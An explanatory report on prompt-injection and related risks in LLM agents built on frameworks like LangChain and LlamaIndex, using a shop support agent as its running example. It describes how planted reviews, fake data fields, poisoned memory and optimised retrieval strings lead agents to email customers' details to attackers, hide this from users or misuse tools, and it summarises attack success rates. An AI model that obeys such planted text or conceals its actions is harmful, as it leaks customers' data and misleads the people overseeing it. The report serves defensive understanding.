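# Security and reliability risks of tool-using LLM agents built on frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex

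## How a framework turns a model's text into actions

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order, move money or send a message by itself. An agent is a program that lets the model do these things. The model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until a task is done. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and process large numbers of documents. Many developers build agents on an agent framework, a software library that runs this cycle and connects the model to data and other systems. LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex are three widely used open-source frameworks.

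Most of the trouble with agents comes from this connection between text and action. A model that only emits text may misinform someone or produce something unsafe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that when the same model is connected to email, databases or a terminal, the same bad output can change the outside world. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

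LangChain defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, and any middleware (code that runs between steps). It is ordinary software that a developer wrote and can change.

### A shop's support agent

An online shop might use an agent to answer its customers. The shop gives the agent four tools, which are functions that the program can run at the model's request. *search_reviews* finds reviews of a product, *get_order* fetches an order from the shop's database, *issue_refund* returns money to a customer's card, and *send_email* sends a message from the shop's address. These are ordinary uses of tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what a model might do, and its sample code includes a function for sending email.

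For each tool, the developer writes a definition consisting of a name, a description and the types of the arguments. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. The description of *issue_refund* might explain that the tool returns money for an order, that the agent should use it only when goods arrive damaged or not at all, and that it needs an order number and an amount. The argument types are machine-readable, but the condition about damaged or missing goods is written in ordinary English. Unless the developer also writes that condition into the function's code, the function will run even if the goods arrived undamaged.

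### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked, and asks for a refund and whether other buyers have had the same problem.

The program first assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the customer's message and anything earlier in the conversation. These are separate objects in the developer's code, but the model receives them as one long text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, where they take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic builds a special system prompt that starts with a sentence announcing the tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and then the developer's own prompt. Markers show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, but how much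 weight the model gives each part depends on its training and is not enforced by the program.

The model then returns either an answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the model might call *search_reviews* with the word "kettle" and *get_order* with the number 4417 in one response. Neither tool has run yet, because the model only writes the calls and the developer's application has to execute them.

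The framework parses the response, finds the function with the right name and runs it with the arguments given. This can take little code. LlamaIndex's documentation page *Agents* includes a short hand-written version of the loop for developers who want full control. It takes the arguments out of the model's response, prints them, and passes them straight to the function. A developer who wants to check whether a call is sensible has to add the check. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments reliably fit the declared types. It ensures that a refund amount is a number, but doesn't check whether the shop owes the customer that amount.

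Finally, the framework appends each result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again with the longer text. OpenAI lets the developer return a result as structured data, an error code or plain prose, and says "the model will interpret that string as needed." The reviews are therefore in the same text as the shop's instructions, and the model may follow a sentence in a review that is phrased as an instruction. An attacker who plants such a sentence is using indirect prompt injection.

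In the kettle case, the second call to the model might produce a request for *issue_refund*, the third a request for *send_email*, and the fourth a few polite sentences and no tool call. The loop would then end, because an agent built with *create_agent*, LangChain's current function for building agents, runs until a response contains no tool calls. If the model keeps requesting tools, the agent stops when it reaches a limit on the number of steps, which LangChain sets at 9,999 by default. A support query is unlikely to need anywhere near that many, and the company advises developers to set a lower limit for agents in production.

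### What each framework supplies

LangChain supplies the loop, a common interface to models from different companies, and middleware. The middleware can retry failed calls, cap the number of model calls, detect personal data or hold a tool call until a person approves it. Developers have to add it themselves, because the default list of middleware in LangChain's reference page is empty. In its simplest form, the shop's agent would therefore pay refunds without a person's approval.

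LangGraph is the layer beneath LangChain, and developers can also use it on its own. LangChain, the company behind both, describes it as a runtime for long-running agents. The developer defines a workflow as a graph, in which nodes are steps and edges determine which step comes next. The nodes read and update a shared state, and some can be fixed code while others call a model. The shop could add a fixed-code node before the refund step to compare the order date with the returns policy, so that the model plays no part in the comparison. LangGraph can also pause a run so that a person can inspect or edit the state, and save checkpoints, which are copies of the state from which a workflow can resume.

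LlamaIndex began in late 2022 as a way to connect models to documents, which remain its speciality. Its standard agent, FunctionAgent, runs much the same loop as LangChain's. AgentWorkflow lets several agents hand a task to one another. According to LlamaIndex's *Building an agent*, a tool can be anything from a simple function to a full query engine, which searches a document collection and answers questions from it.

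LlamaIndex has argued that general-purpose frameworks, including its own and LangChain's, "aren't as central as they used to be". Models now manage longer chains of reasoning inside a simple loop, and coding agents can write the connecting code that a library used to provide. The company made this argument while explaining its own shift in focus to document processing, and in the same text, it reports 5.2 million downloads of the framework a month. The framework is also still maintained, and LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2026) lists a new release of the core library in August 2026. A developer who writes the loop by hand instead of using a framework still gives the model the same text and connects it to the same functions.

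### The older interfaces

Writing about security flaws in these frameworks often uses names that are missing from the current documentation. LangChain started in October 2022 with "chains", fixed sequences of steps, and added general-purpose agents that December. According to LangChain, those first agents had the model write its tool calls as JSON, a common format for structured data, inside its ordinary reply, and the library then parsed the reply to work out which tool to run. In 2023 OpenAI began returning tool calls as a separate part of the response. Other companies did the same, and LangChain switched to the new method.

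Older LangChain agents ran on the AgentExecutor class. LangChain recalls in its company column, *Harrison's In the Loop*, that users complained in the summer of 2023 that its high-level interfaces got in the way when they tried to customise them for production. The company responded by releasing LangGraph in early 2024, and then began to phase out AgentExecutor. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, replaced all the old chains and agents with a single agent interface that runs on LangGraph. *create_agent* replaced LangGraph's *create_react_agent*, and LangChain moved the legacy chains and retrievers to a separate package, langchain-classic, which developers can still install.

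LlamaIndex made a similar cut in 2025. According to the release notes, version 0.13.0 removed AgentRunner, OpenAIAgent, FunctionCallingAgent and the older ReActAgent. One of the replacements is also named ReActAgent, so a write-up that mentions a ReActAgent may refer to the old code or the new.

The framework version matters a lot in some security reports and hardly at all in others. A bug in a particular class affects only the systems that run that class, which may include old applications that nobody has migrated. But an attack that works by inserting text into the model's input doesn't depend on whether the framework finds the tool call in prose or receives it in a separate field.

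### How retrieval works

A shop with 200,000 reviews cannot paste them all into a prompt. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program splits the documents into passages ("chunks"), computes an embedding for each and stores the embeddings in an index. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a query arrives, a retriever embeds it in the same way, searches the index for the nearest entries and appends the matching passages to the model's context (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*).

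Nearness in this sense measures what a passage is about, not who wrote it or whether it is true. A review that an attacker wrote about cracked kettles will match a question about cracked kettles as well as an honest review will, perhaps better if the attacker has guessed how customers phrase the question.

The search can run before the model sees the request, or the model can trigger it with a tool call, as it does with *search_reviews*. In a newer pattern, the agent uses tools to open and search files, and chooses what to read next based on what it has found. LlamaIndex reports that this can beat simple embedding search and has made the splitting and indexing less critical. It changes little for security, since the passages end up in the prompt either way.

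### Where strangers' text comes in and money goes out

The four tools differ in whose text they bring in and what they change. A side effect is a change a tool makes in the world that remains even if the rest of the workflow fails.

| Tool | Whose text it returns | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| *search_reviews* | Anyone who can post a review | None |
| *get_order* | The shop's, plus names, addresses and delivery notes that customers typed | None |
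| *issue_refund* | The payment service's | Money leaves the shop |
| *send_email* | The mail service's | A message leaves the shop under its name |

The customer's message is also untrusted. The dangerous route runs from the top two rows, through the model, to the bottom two. For this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output a system must validate before acting on it, and they include tool outputs, web pages and emails in the content to handle defensively. A tool that only reads can still contribute to harm. Once *get_order* has put a home address into the conversation, *send_email* can send it out.

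The shop wrote these four tools itself. It could also connect to tools run by other organisations, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An agent using MCP retrieves the definitions of a server's tools and then calls them, so developers don't have to write a separate integration for every service. But the tool descriptions, which the model reads alongside the developer's instructions, may then be written by someone the developer doesn't know.

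### Software flaws, attacks and plain mistakes

Agents also have the ordinary weaknesses of software. A publicly known flaw usually gets a CVE, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that patches, news stories and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Many flaws also get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The base score, which most reports quote, reflects how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not how often it has been attacked. CVEs suit a bug in a library, which a new version can fix, better than they suit an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's review, because in that case every line of code may be working as its author intended.

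Some of the worst flaws allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. On the shop's server, this could expose the database password and payment keys that the four tools use. The attacker would then not need to manipulate the model.

A security failure involves an attacker, as when an agent refunds a stranger because a review contained an instruction to do so. A reliability failure can happen without one. For example, an agent might refund the right customer twice because the payment service was slow to respond and the request was retried. LangChain lists rate limits, model timeouts and temporary errors in outside services as faults that agents encounter in production but rarely in development. The same weakness can cause both kinds of failure, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as something that an adversary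 can exploit or that can be triggered by accident. For example, if *issue_refund* has no upper limit on the amount, either a fraudster or a misplaced decimal point could cause an excessive refund.

The difference matters most when interpreting failure rates. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 1% of cases. If these are honest mistakes spread over ordinary customers, the shop can estimate the cost and decide whether to bear it. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A real attacker would also drop the wordings that fail and improve the ones that nearly work.

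## How instructions hidden in retrieved content take over an agent

A conventional database keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types a database command into the name field and the shop's program uses the database properly, the database stores it as a name. A language model has no such mechanism, because it receives the shop's policy and a stranger's review in the same text.

The markers that label each part of the model's input work only because the model was trained on many examples to act on user text and treat tool text as information. It usually does so, but nothing in the software stops it from acting on an instruction in a tool result.

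Until early 2023, researchers mostly assumed that prompt injections came from the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that retrieval also lets anyone whose text the model might fetch attempt one, and they named this attack indirect prompt injection. They put instructions in the invisible comments of a web page, and Bing Chat followed them when a user opened the page beside it. Bing Chat would end the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a page. They also built mock assistants, one version of which used LangChain. In one demonstration, an incoming email made an assistant look up the user's contacts and send them the same instructions. These demonstrations used prepared content, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

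### What the role markers do

A model that obeys a command in a tool result might recognize that the command came from a tool and follow it anyway, or it might lose track of where the command came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence for the second explanation in models' internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

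The researchers then placed messages written by real users inside tool markers, where a command in a product review would appear. Although the markers labeled the messages as tool output, the classifier gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output in all four models. The models identified the source of the text mainly by how it sounded.

How closely a command registered as user text also predicted whether the agent followed it. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a file of secrets, and they varied the words around the command. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts when the command registered least like user text, and in 70% when it registered most like user text. Wordings that labelled the text that followed as coming from the user made up 24% of those tested, but all of the top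 5% for resemblance to user text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that when models resist injections, they do so by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking who wrote each piece of text. Internal measurements support this for the four models they examined, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. The conclusion is less certain for the largest commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect them in the same way.

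### Getting the review in front of the model

Suppose an attacker posts a review of the shop's kettle. Most of it is an ordinary complaint about cracking. In the rest, the attacker addresses any AI assistant that reads the review and describes emailing the customer's order details to an outside address as routine procedure. A week later, a customer gives order number 4417 and asks whether other buyers' kettles have cracked.

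The attack can begin only if the shop accepts the review and adds its full text to the search index. The attacker needs an account and a moderation process that checks for spam and abuse but not for sentences addressed to software. People do plant such text on real web pages, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) studies how common it is.

The search then has to pick this review out of 200,000. It ranks passages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. If the shop gives the model the top five results, the planted review has to score higher than the fifth-best honest one. Most earlier experiments didn't test this step. For example, they had the user ask about the latest email when that email was the malicious one.

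Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether an attacker could get malicious text retrieved from 11 standard document collections, the largest of which held 8.8 million documents. They planted one malicious text for each question. On its own, the text never reached the top five search results. They then put a short string of tokens (words and pieces of words) in front of it. To find this string, their program generated thousands of random strings, used the embedding model to measure how close each one brought the text to the target question, and produced more strings like the best ones. This cost about 21 cents per question with OpenAI's embedding model. In seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough to get the text into the top five almost every time.

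The attack's success depended on how well the honest documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Hundreds of detailed complaints about a kettle cracking would therefore make its reviews harder to attack than those of a kettle with three vague reviews.

The finding that plain malicious text is never retrieved probably understates the risk to the shop. That test used an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, which was unrelated to any of the questions, but a malicious review could be about something customers ask about, such as cracked kettles. In a separate experiment with a company's emails, Chang and colleagues copied the user's question to the top of the malicious email. That alone put the email in the top five search results every time in three of the four attacks on a single agent, even though the agent often reworded the question before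 searching.

However, the optimised strings depend on the embedding model. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, and the researchers suspect that an attacker needs to know or guess which model the target uses. They also tested only plain embedding search. Some systems combine it with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results, and either might rank the planted text lower.

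Some content doesn't have to compete with other text to be retrieved. *get_order* fetches a record by its number, so whatever a customer typed in the delivery note reaches the model every time someone looks up that order. This route is narrower because the attacker's note appears only with the attacker's own order, which makes it more useful for cheating the shop than for stealing from other customers.

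### From search result to tool call

Once the review is in the model's context, the attack works only if the model follows the planted sentences instead of ignoring them or reporting them to the customer. In the email experiment, a single agent running GPT-4o retrieved a malicious email every time but ran the code in it in only 2–4% of trials. A team of agents running the same model ran the code in 72–80% of trials. Chang and colleagues think this may be because the agent that ran the code got it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's original request.

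If the shop's model follows the instructions in the review, it calls *get_order* to find the customer's details, which it may have needed to do anyway. It then calls *send_email* with the attacker's address as the recipient. The framework runs this call like any other, and the tool sends the message using the shop's credentials.

This step succeeds only if the shop has given the agent a tool that reads personal data and an email function that can send it to any recipient, without requiring a person to approve messages. If the function could send email only to the address on the order, the attack would fail here, even if the model fully followed the injected instructions.

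### What the customer sees

The model now tells the customer that several buyers do report cracks near the handle. It may not mention the email. The planted text can include an instruction to leave it out, but this may be unnecessary, because the customer asked about kettles and a reply about kettles looks complete.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public hacking competition in which attackers also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Most agent products keep a log of tool calls that would reveal this, but Dziemian and colleagues argue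 that the logs are too long and complicated for users to check.

The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. In seven scenarios, an attack only had to make the agent take the harmful action, so the total includes some attacks that a user might have noticed. Contestants also saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to cause. Someone hiding instructions in a review for an unknown shop agent to read would have to guess both.

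Concealing the email makes no difference to the first victim, whose details have already been sent, but it affects how long the attack lasts. A customer who reads that the shop has just emailed their address to a stranger will probably complain that day. If customers aren't told, the review can keep causing the agent to leak the details of everyone whose question retrieves it.

### False data that contains no order

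An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a tool result usually mixes system-generated data with text written by strangers. An order record might contain a status set by the shop's software and a delivery note typed by the customer, separated by punctuation and field names. If the delivery note imitates that punctuation, the model may read part of it as a separate field, such as one recording that staff have confirmed the damage. The agent then correctly applies the shop's refund policy to false data and pays the customer.

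Choi and colleagues distinguish instruction injection, in which the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, from data injection, in which it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data. An ordinary lie in a review doesn't count as data injection, because the model correctly treats it as a stranger's claim.

One of their attacks used a product review. Some browsing agents give the model a simplified list of what is on a page, with a number for each button. The researchers wrote a review that looked like a list entry for a "Read More" button but used the number of the "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of the text, and the program clicked "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click,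 but the request didn't identify the button. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

Ordinary software usually handles untrusted text by "escaping" its punctuation, which means marking it so that a parser won't treat it as structure. Escaping is much less useful with a model, because a model can treat text as structure if it merely looks similar. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's value in 41.8% of tests when the fake fields used escaped quotation marks, and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

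In a simulated office environment, 49.1% of the data attacks and 0.2% of the instruction attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2. The instruction attacks came from an existing benchmark, while Choi and colleagues wrote the data attacks for their study, so some of the gap may reflect how familiar the older attacks have become. Even so, learning to distrust commands does little to protect a model from text that contains none.

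### Instructions that stay in memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, such as a customer's preferences, and retrieve them later. An injected instruction that gets into these notes can outlast the text that carried it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an assistant that saved part of an attack to its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation and it read the instruction again.

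In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a saved rule affects an agent's choice of tools. They took 36 tools from the LangChain catalogue and 36 from the LlamaIndex catalogue, made a safe and a risky version of each tool, and saved a rule in the agent's memory to use the risky one. They then cleared the conversation and gave the agent ordinary tasks. It chose the risky tool in 97–100% of them, depending on the model and framework. With an empty memory or harmless notes, it never did. Other saved rules made agents carry out steps in an unsafe order in 53–69% of tasks. Even after the researchers typed corrections into the conversation, the agents went back to the risky tool on later tasks.

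The rule can do any of this only if it gets into the agent's memory. When the agent summarised conversations before saving them, the rule stayed in the summary only 61–64% of the time, but every rule that stayed in then worked. This suggests that a shop should concentrate on controlling what its agent saves.

The agent's standing instructions made the rules somewhat stronger by giving saved preferences priority over default guidelines. Removing that wording lowered the rate only to about 94% for two of the models and left the third at 100%. A more important limitation is that Xu and colleagues planted the rules by talking to the agent, so they show what a saved rule can do, but not how often an agent would save text from a product review as a rule.

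An attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested, then followed the attacker's instructions in it and asked whether the summary had been helpful. Answering either yes or no made Copilot save a malicious instruction that affected later conversations.

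### Results that steer the next tool

An agent works by letting the result of one tool influence how it uses the next. This also lets an attacker who controls one source of text reach tools unrelated to that source. In an attack on agents connected to GitHub through MCP, the attacker posts what looks like a normal bug report in a public project. When the user asks the agent to deal with it, the report leads the agent to read the user's private projects and publish what it found in the public one. The user's account has permission for each of these calls, so checking permissions one call at a time wouldn't catch the leak.

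An attacker can also split the instructions across sources. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page got the agent to start a local server that exposed its files and then visit a second page, which got it to open the server to the internet.

The misleading result can come from a malicious tool as well as from planted text. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a tool that offered to prepare searches for a YouTube search tool in LangChain. If the user's request mentioned a certain political candidate, it returned a search for a scandal about that candidate, which the agent passed to the YouTube tool. They tested 66 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex catalogues and found that an attacker could get a malicious tool called before or after at least 75% of them, mainly through the malicious tool's description. The attacker first has to persuade a developer to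 install the tool, which is much harder than posting a review.

### Why one defence doesn't cover them all

Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for. If a document says to send a completed report to a certain address, an agent should do so if it was asked to carry out the document's instructions, but not if it was asked to summarise the document. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues therefore classify each injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it. They use nine dimensions with two categories each, chosen because a change of category can change which defences work.

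| Dimension | The two categories | Why it matters to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted under the system's policy | Limits on untrusted text miss an attack from a trusted source |
| Fragmentation | One text or several | Each text may look harmless when a filter checks it alone |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | A person may see less of a page than the model receives |
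| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | The model may understand something that a filter or reviewer doesn't |
| Condition | Always active, or active only in certain circumstances | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state | One-off, or saved for later tasks | Deleting the original text leaves the saved rule in place |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Related instructions look like the content the user wanted |
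| Intended effect | Changes which tools run, or only their arguments and the reply | Checks on which tools run miss a changed amount or recipient |
| User's task | Disrupted or completed | A correct answer may hide an extra action |

The planted review is one of the easier attacks for the shop to block, because it comes from an untrusted source and adds a call to *send_email* that the customer never asked for. The shop could decide which tools a request needs before the agent reads any reviews, and block the rest. That wouldn't help if the customer had asked for a refund and the review only changed the amount, because *issue_refund* would already be allowed. If the agent had saved the instruction as a note, it might treat the note as the shop's own trusted data in a later conversation.

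Data injection fits the scheme less well because the nine dimensions describe an injected instruction, and a fake order status, for example, doesn't contain one. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues don't claim their list is complete and expect others to add to it.

They also used the scheme to look for gaps in nine existing benchmarks. Of the 144 possible pairings of categories from different dimensions, 19 didn't appear in any of them. To see whether such differences matter, they took 40 attacks that GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted without any extra defence and rewrote them to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at arguments or replies. Seven of the 40 then succeeded. The test was small, and some of the successes may be due to the new wording rather than these changes.

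## How often models obey injected instructions in tests

Researchers measure how well a model resists injection by staging attacks and counting how many succeed. The attack success rate they report can be the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These rates can differ widely. In one test in Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5, the *System Card* (2026), 0.56% of attempts to hijack a coding agent succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

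AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, was an early standard for such tests. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated accounts, such as email and banking, and puts an attacker's instructions in the tool results. It has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. According to Dziemian and colleagues, it covers agents that call tools but not those that write code or operate a screen, and it doesn't require the attacker to hide the attack from the user.

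A fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly because developers learn to block it and attackers switch to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. Anthropic has stopped reporting a later benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. Newer tests therefore use fresh attacks found by paid people or by models trained to find them.

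### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public test of this kind is the hacking competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells attack testing. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios and had models in the contest. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out one company.

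Each of the 41 scenarios was a prepared conversation with a gap for the attacker's text, for example in a review, an email or a code comment. The agent then had one turn to respond and could call several tools in that turn. Eighteen scenarios involved business and household tools, 15 involved coding and eight involved operating a screen.

In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealing the attack. The reply had to score above 7 on each criterion. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

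Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude a first round of four. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

The concealment check lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the check in about 53% of those cases. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only 23.7% of the time, so it obeyed the attacker roughly four times as often as its 0.5% rate indicates.

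More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a graduate-level science test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance to attacks was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

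Attackers succeeded most often against tool-using agents, the kind most like the shop's, with a success rate of 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. Some of this gap may come from the test itself. The researchers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may be more similar to the models' safety training data, while a language model made up some of the tool results in the other scenarios.

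### How far the competition's rates apply to real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. One reason is that participants knew the conversation and the target tool call in advance. The researchers also asked companies to switch off the filters that some normally run around their models.

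In other respects, the test was harder for attackers than real life would be. They had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The rate is also an average over all participants, including beginners and people trying out half-formed ideas, so an expert attacker would probably do better. A few skilled participants had a large effect on the results. One wrote a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

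The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent only with attacks that beat weak models could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. An attacker can develop an attack on the most resistant model available and expect it to work on many others.

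An attack that has worked once doesn't work every time. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. That success rate is enough for an attacker who has planted instructions in a review, because each customer question that retrieves the review gives the attacker another attempt.

### What the laboratories report

Model developers publish newer figures, but each company chooses the setup for testing its own product and has an interest in the outcome.

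Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports results from a follow-up to the competition with 28 new scenarios. The benchmark contains 1,130 of the attacks that people found, selected because they worked well across models. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from an article about the card in The Decoder, a technology news site.

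| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the best models of that generation from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

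Extra filters on Anthropic's models probably don't explain the gap, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. But Anthropic helped build the benchmark, and after the first competition Gray Swan gave each laboratory the attacks against its own models. Some of the improvement since then may come from training on similar attacks.

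Anthropic also ran three tests in which the attackers could refine their attacks. The results below are for models that reason before answering and have no extra safeguards.

| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
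| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |

Opus 5 did much better in all three. In the coding test, however, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, which may have made Opus 5 look somewhat stronger. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

Models that did well on one test didn't always do well on another. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark but had the lowest attack success rate in the browser test, at 0.93%. Reasoning before answering also had inconsistent effects. For Opus 4.8, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. A team choosing a model therefore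 needs results from an agent that does similar work, preferably its own.

Anthropic has released several models since July, so the July figures describe an older generation. The injection tests in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 let a filter pass requests to Opus 4.8, so they measure a combination of models and software. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic launched another model in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

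### An attacker trained by OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes training a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack a group of defending models with injected instructions. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs.

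In OpenAI's copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so a difference in attempts could explain some of the gap. The result still suggests that the human participants missed many weaknesses.

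GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could practise on a close simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Few attackers would have such a good simulation, but one who did could perfect an attack without the shop's operators seeing the failed attempts.

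OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The test scenarios were new to the model, but it had trained against the same attacker. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

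### Why the rates can't be compared directly

OpenAI measured a 0.05% failure rate for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic measured 3.1%, about 60 times as high. Both can be right because they tested different attacks. OpenAI counted direct injections that GPT-Red wrote, while Anthropic counted indirect injections that people had written and the benchmark's makers had selected because they worked on several models. A shop can't tell from either rate what share of malicious reviews would succeed.

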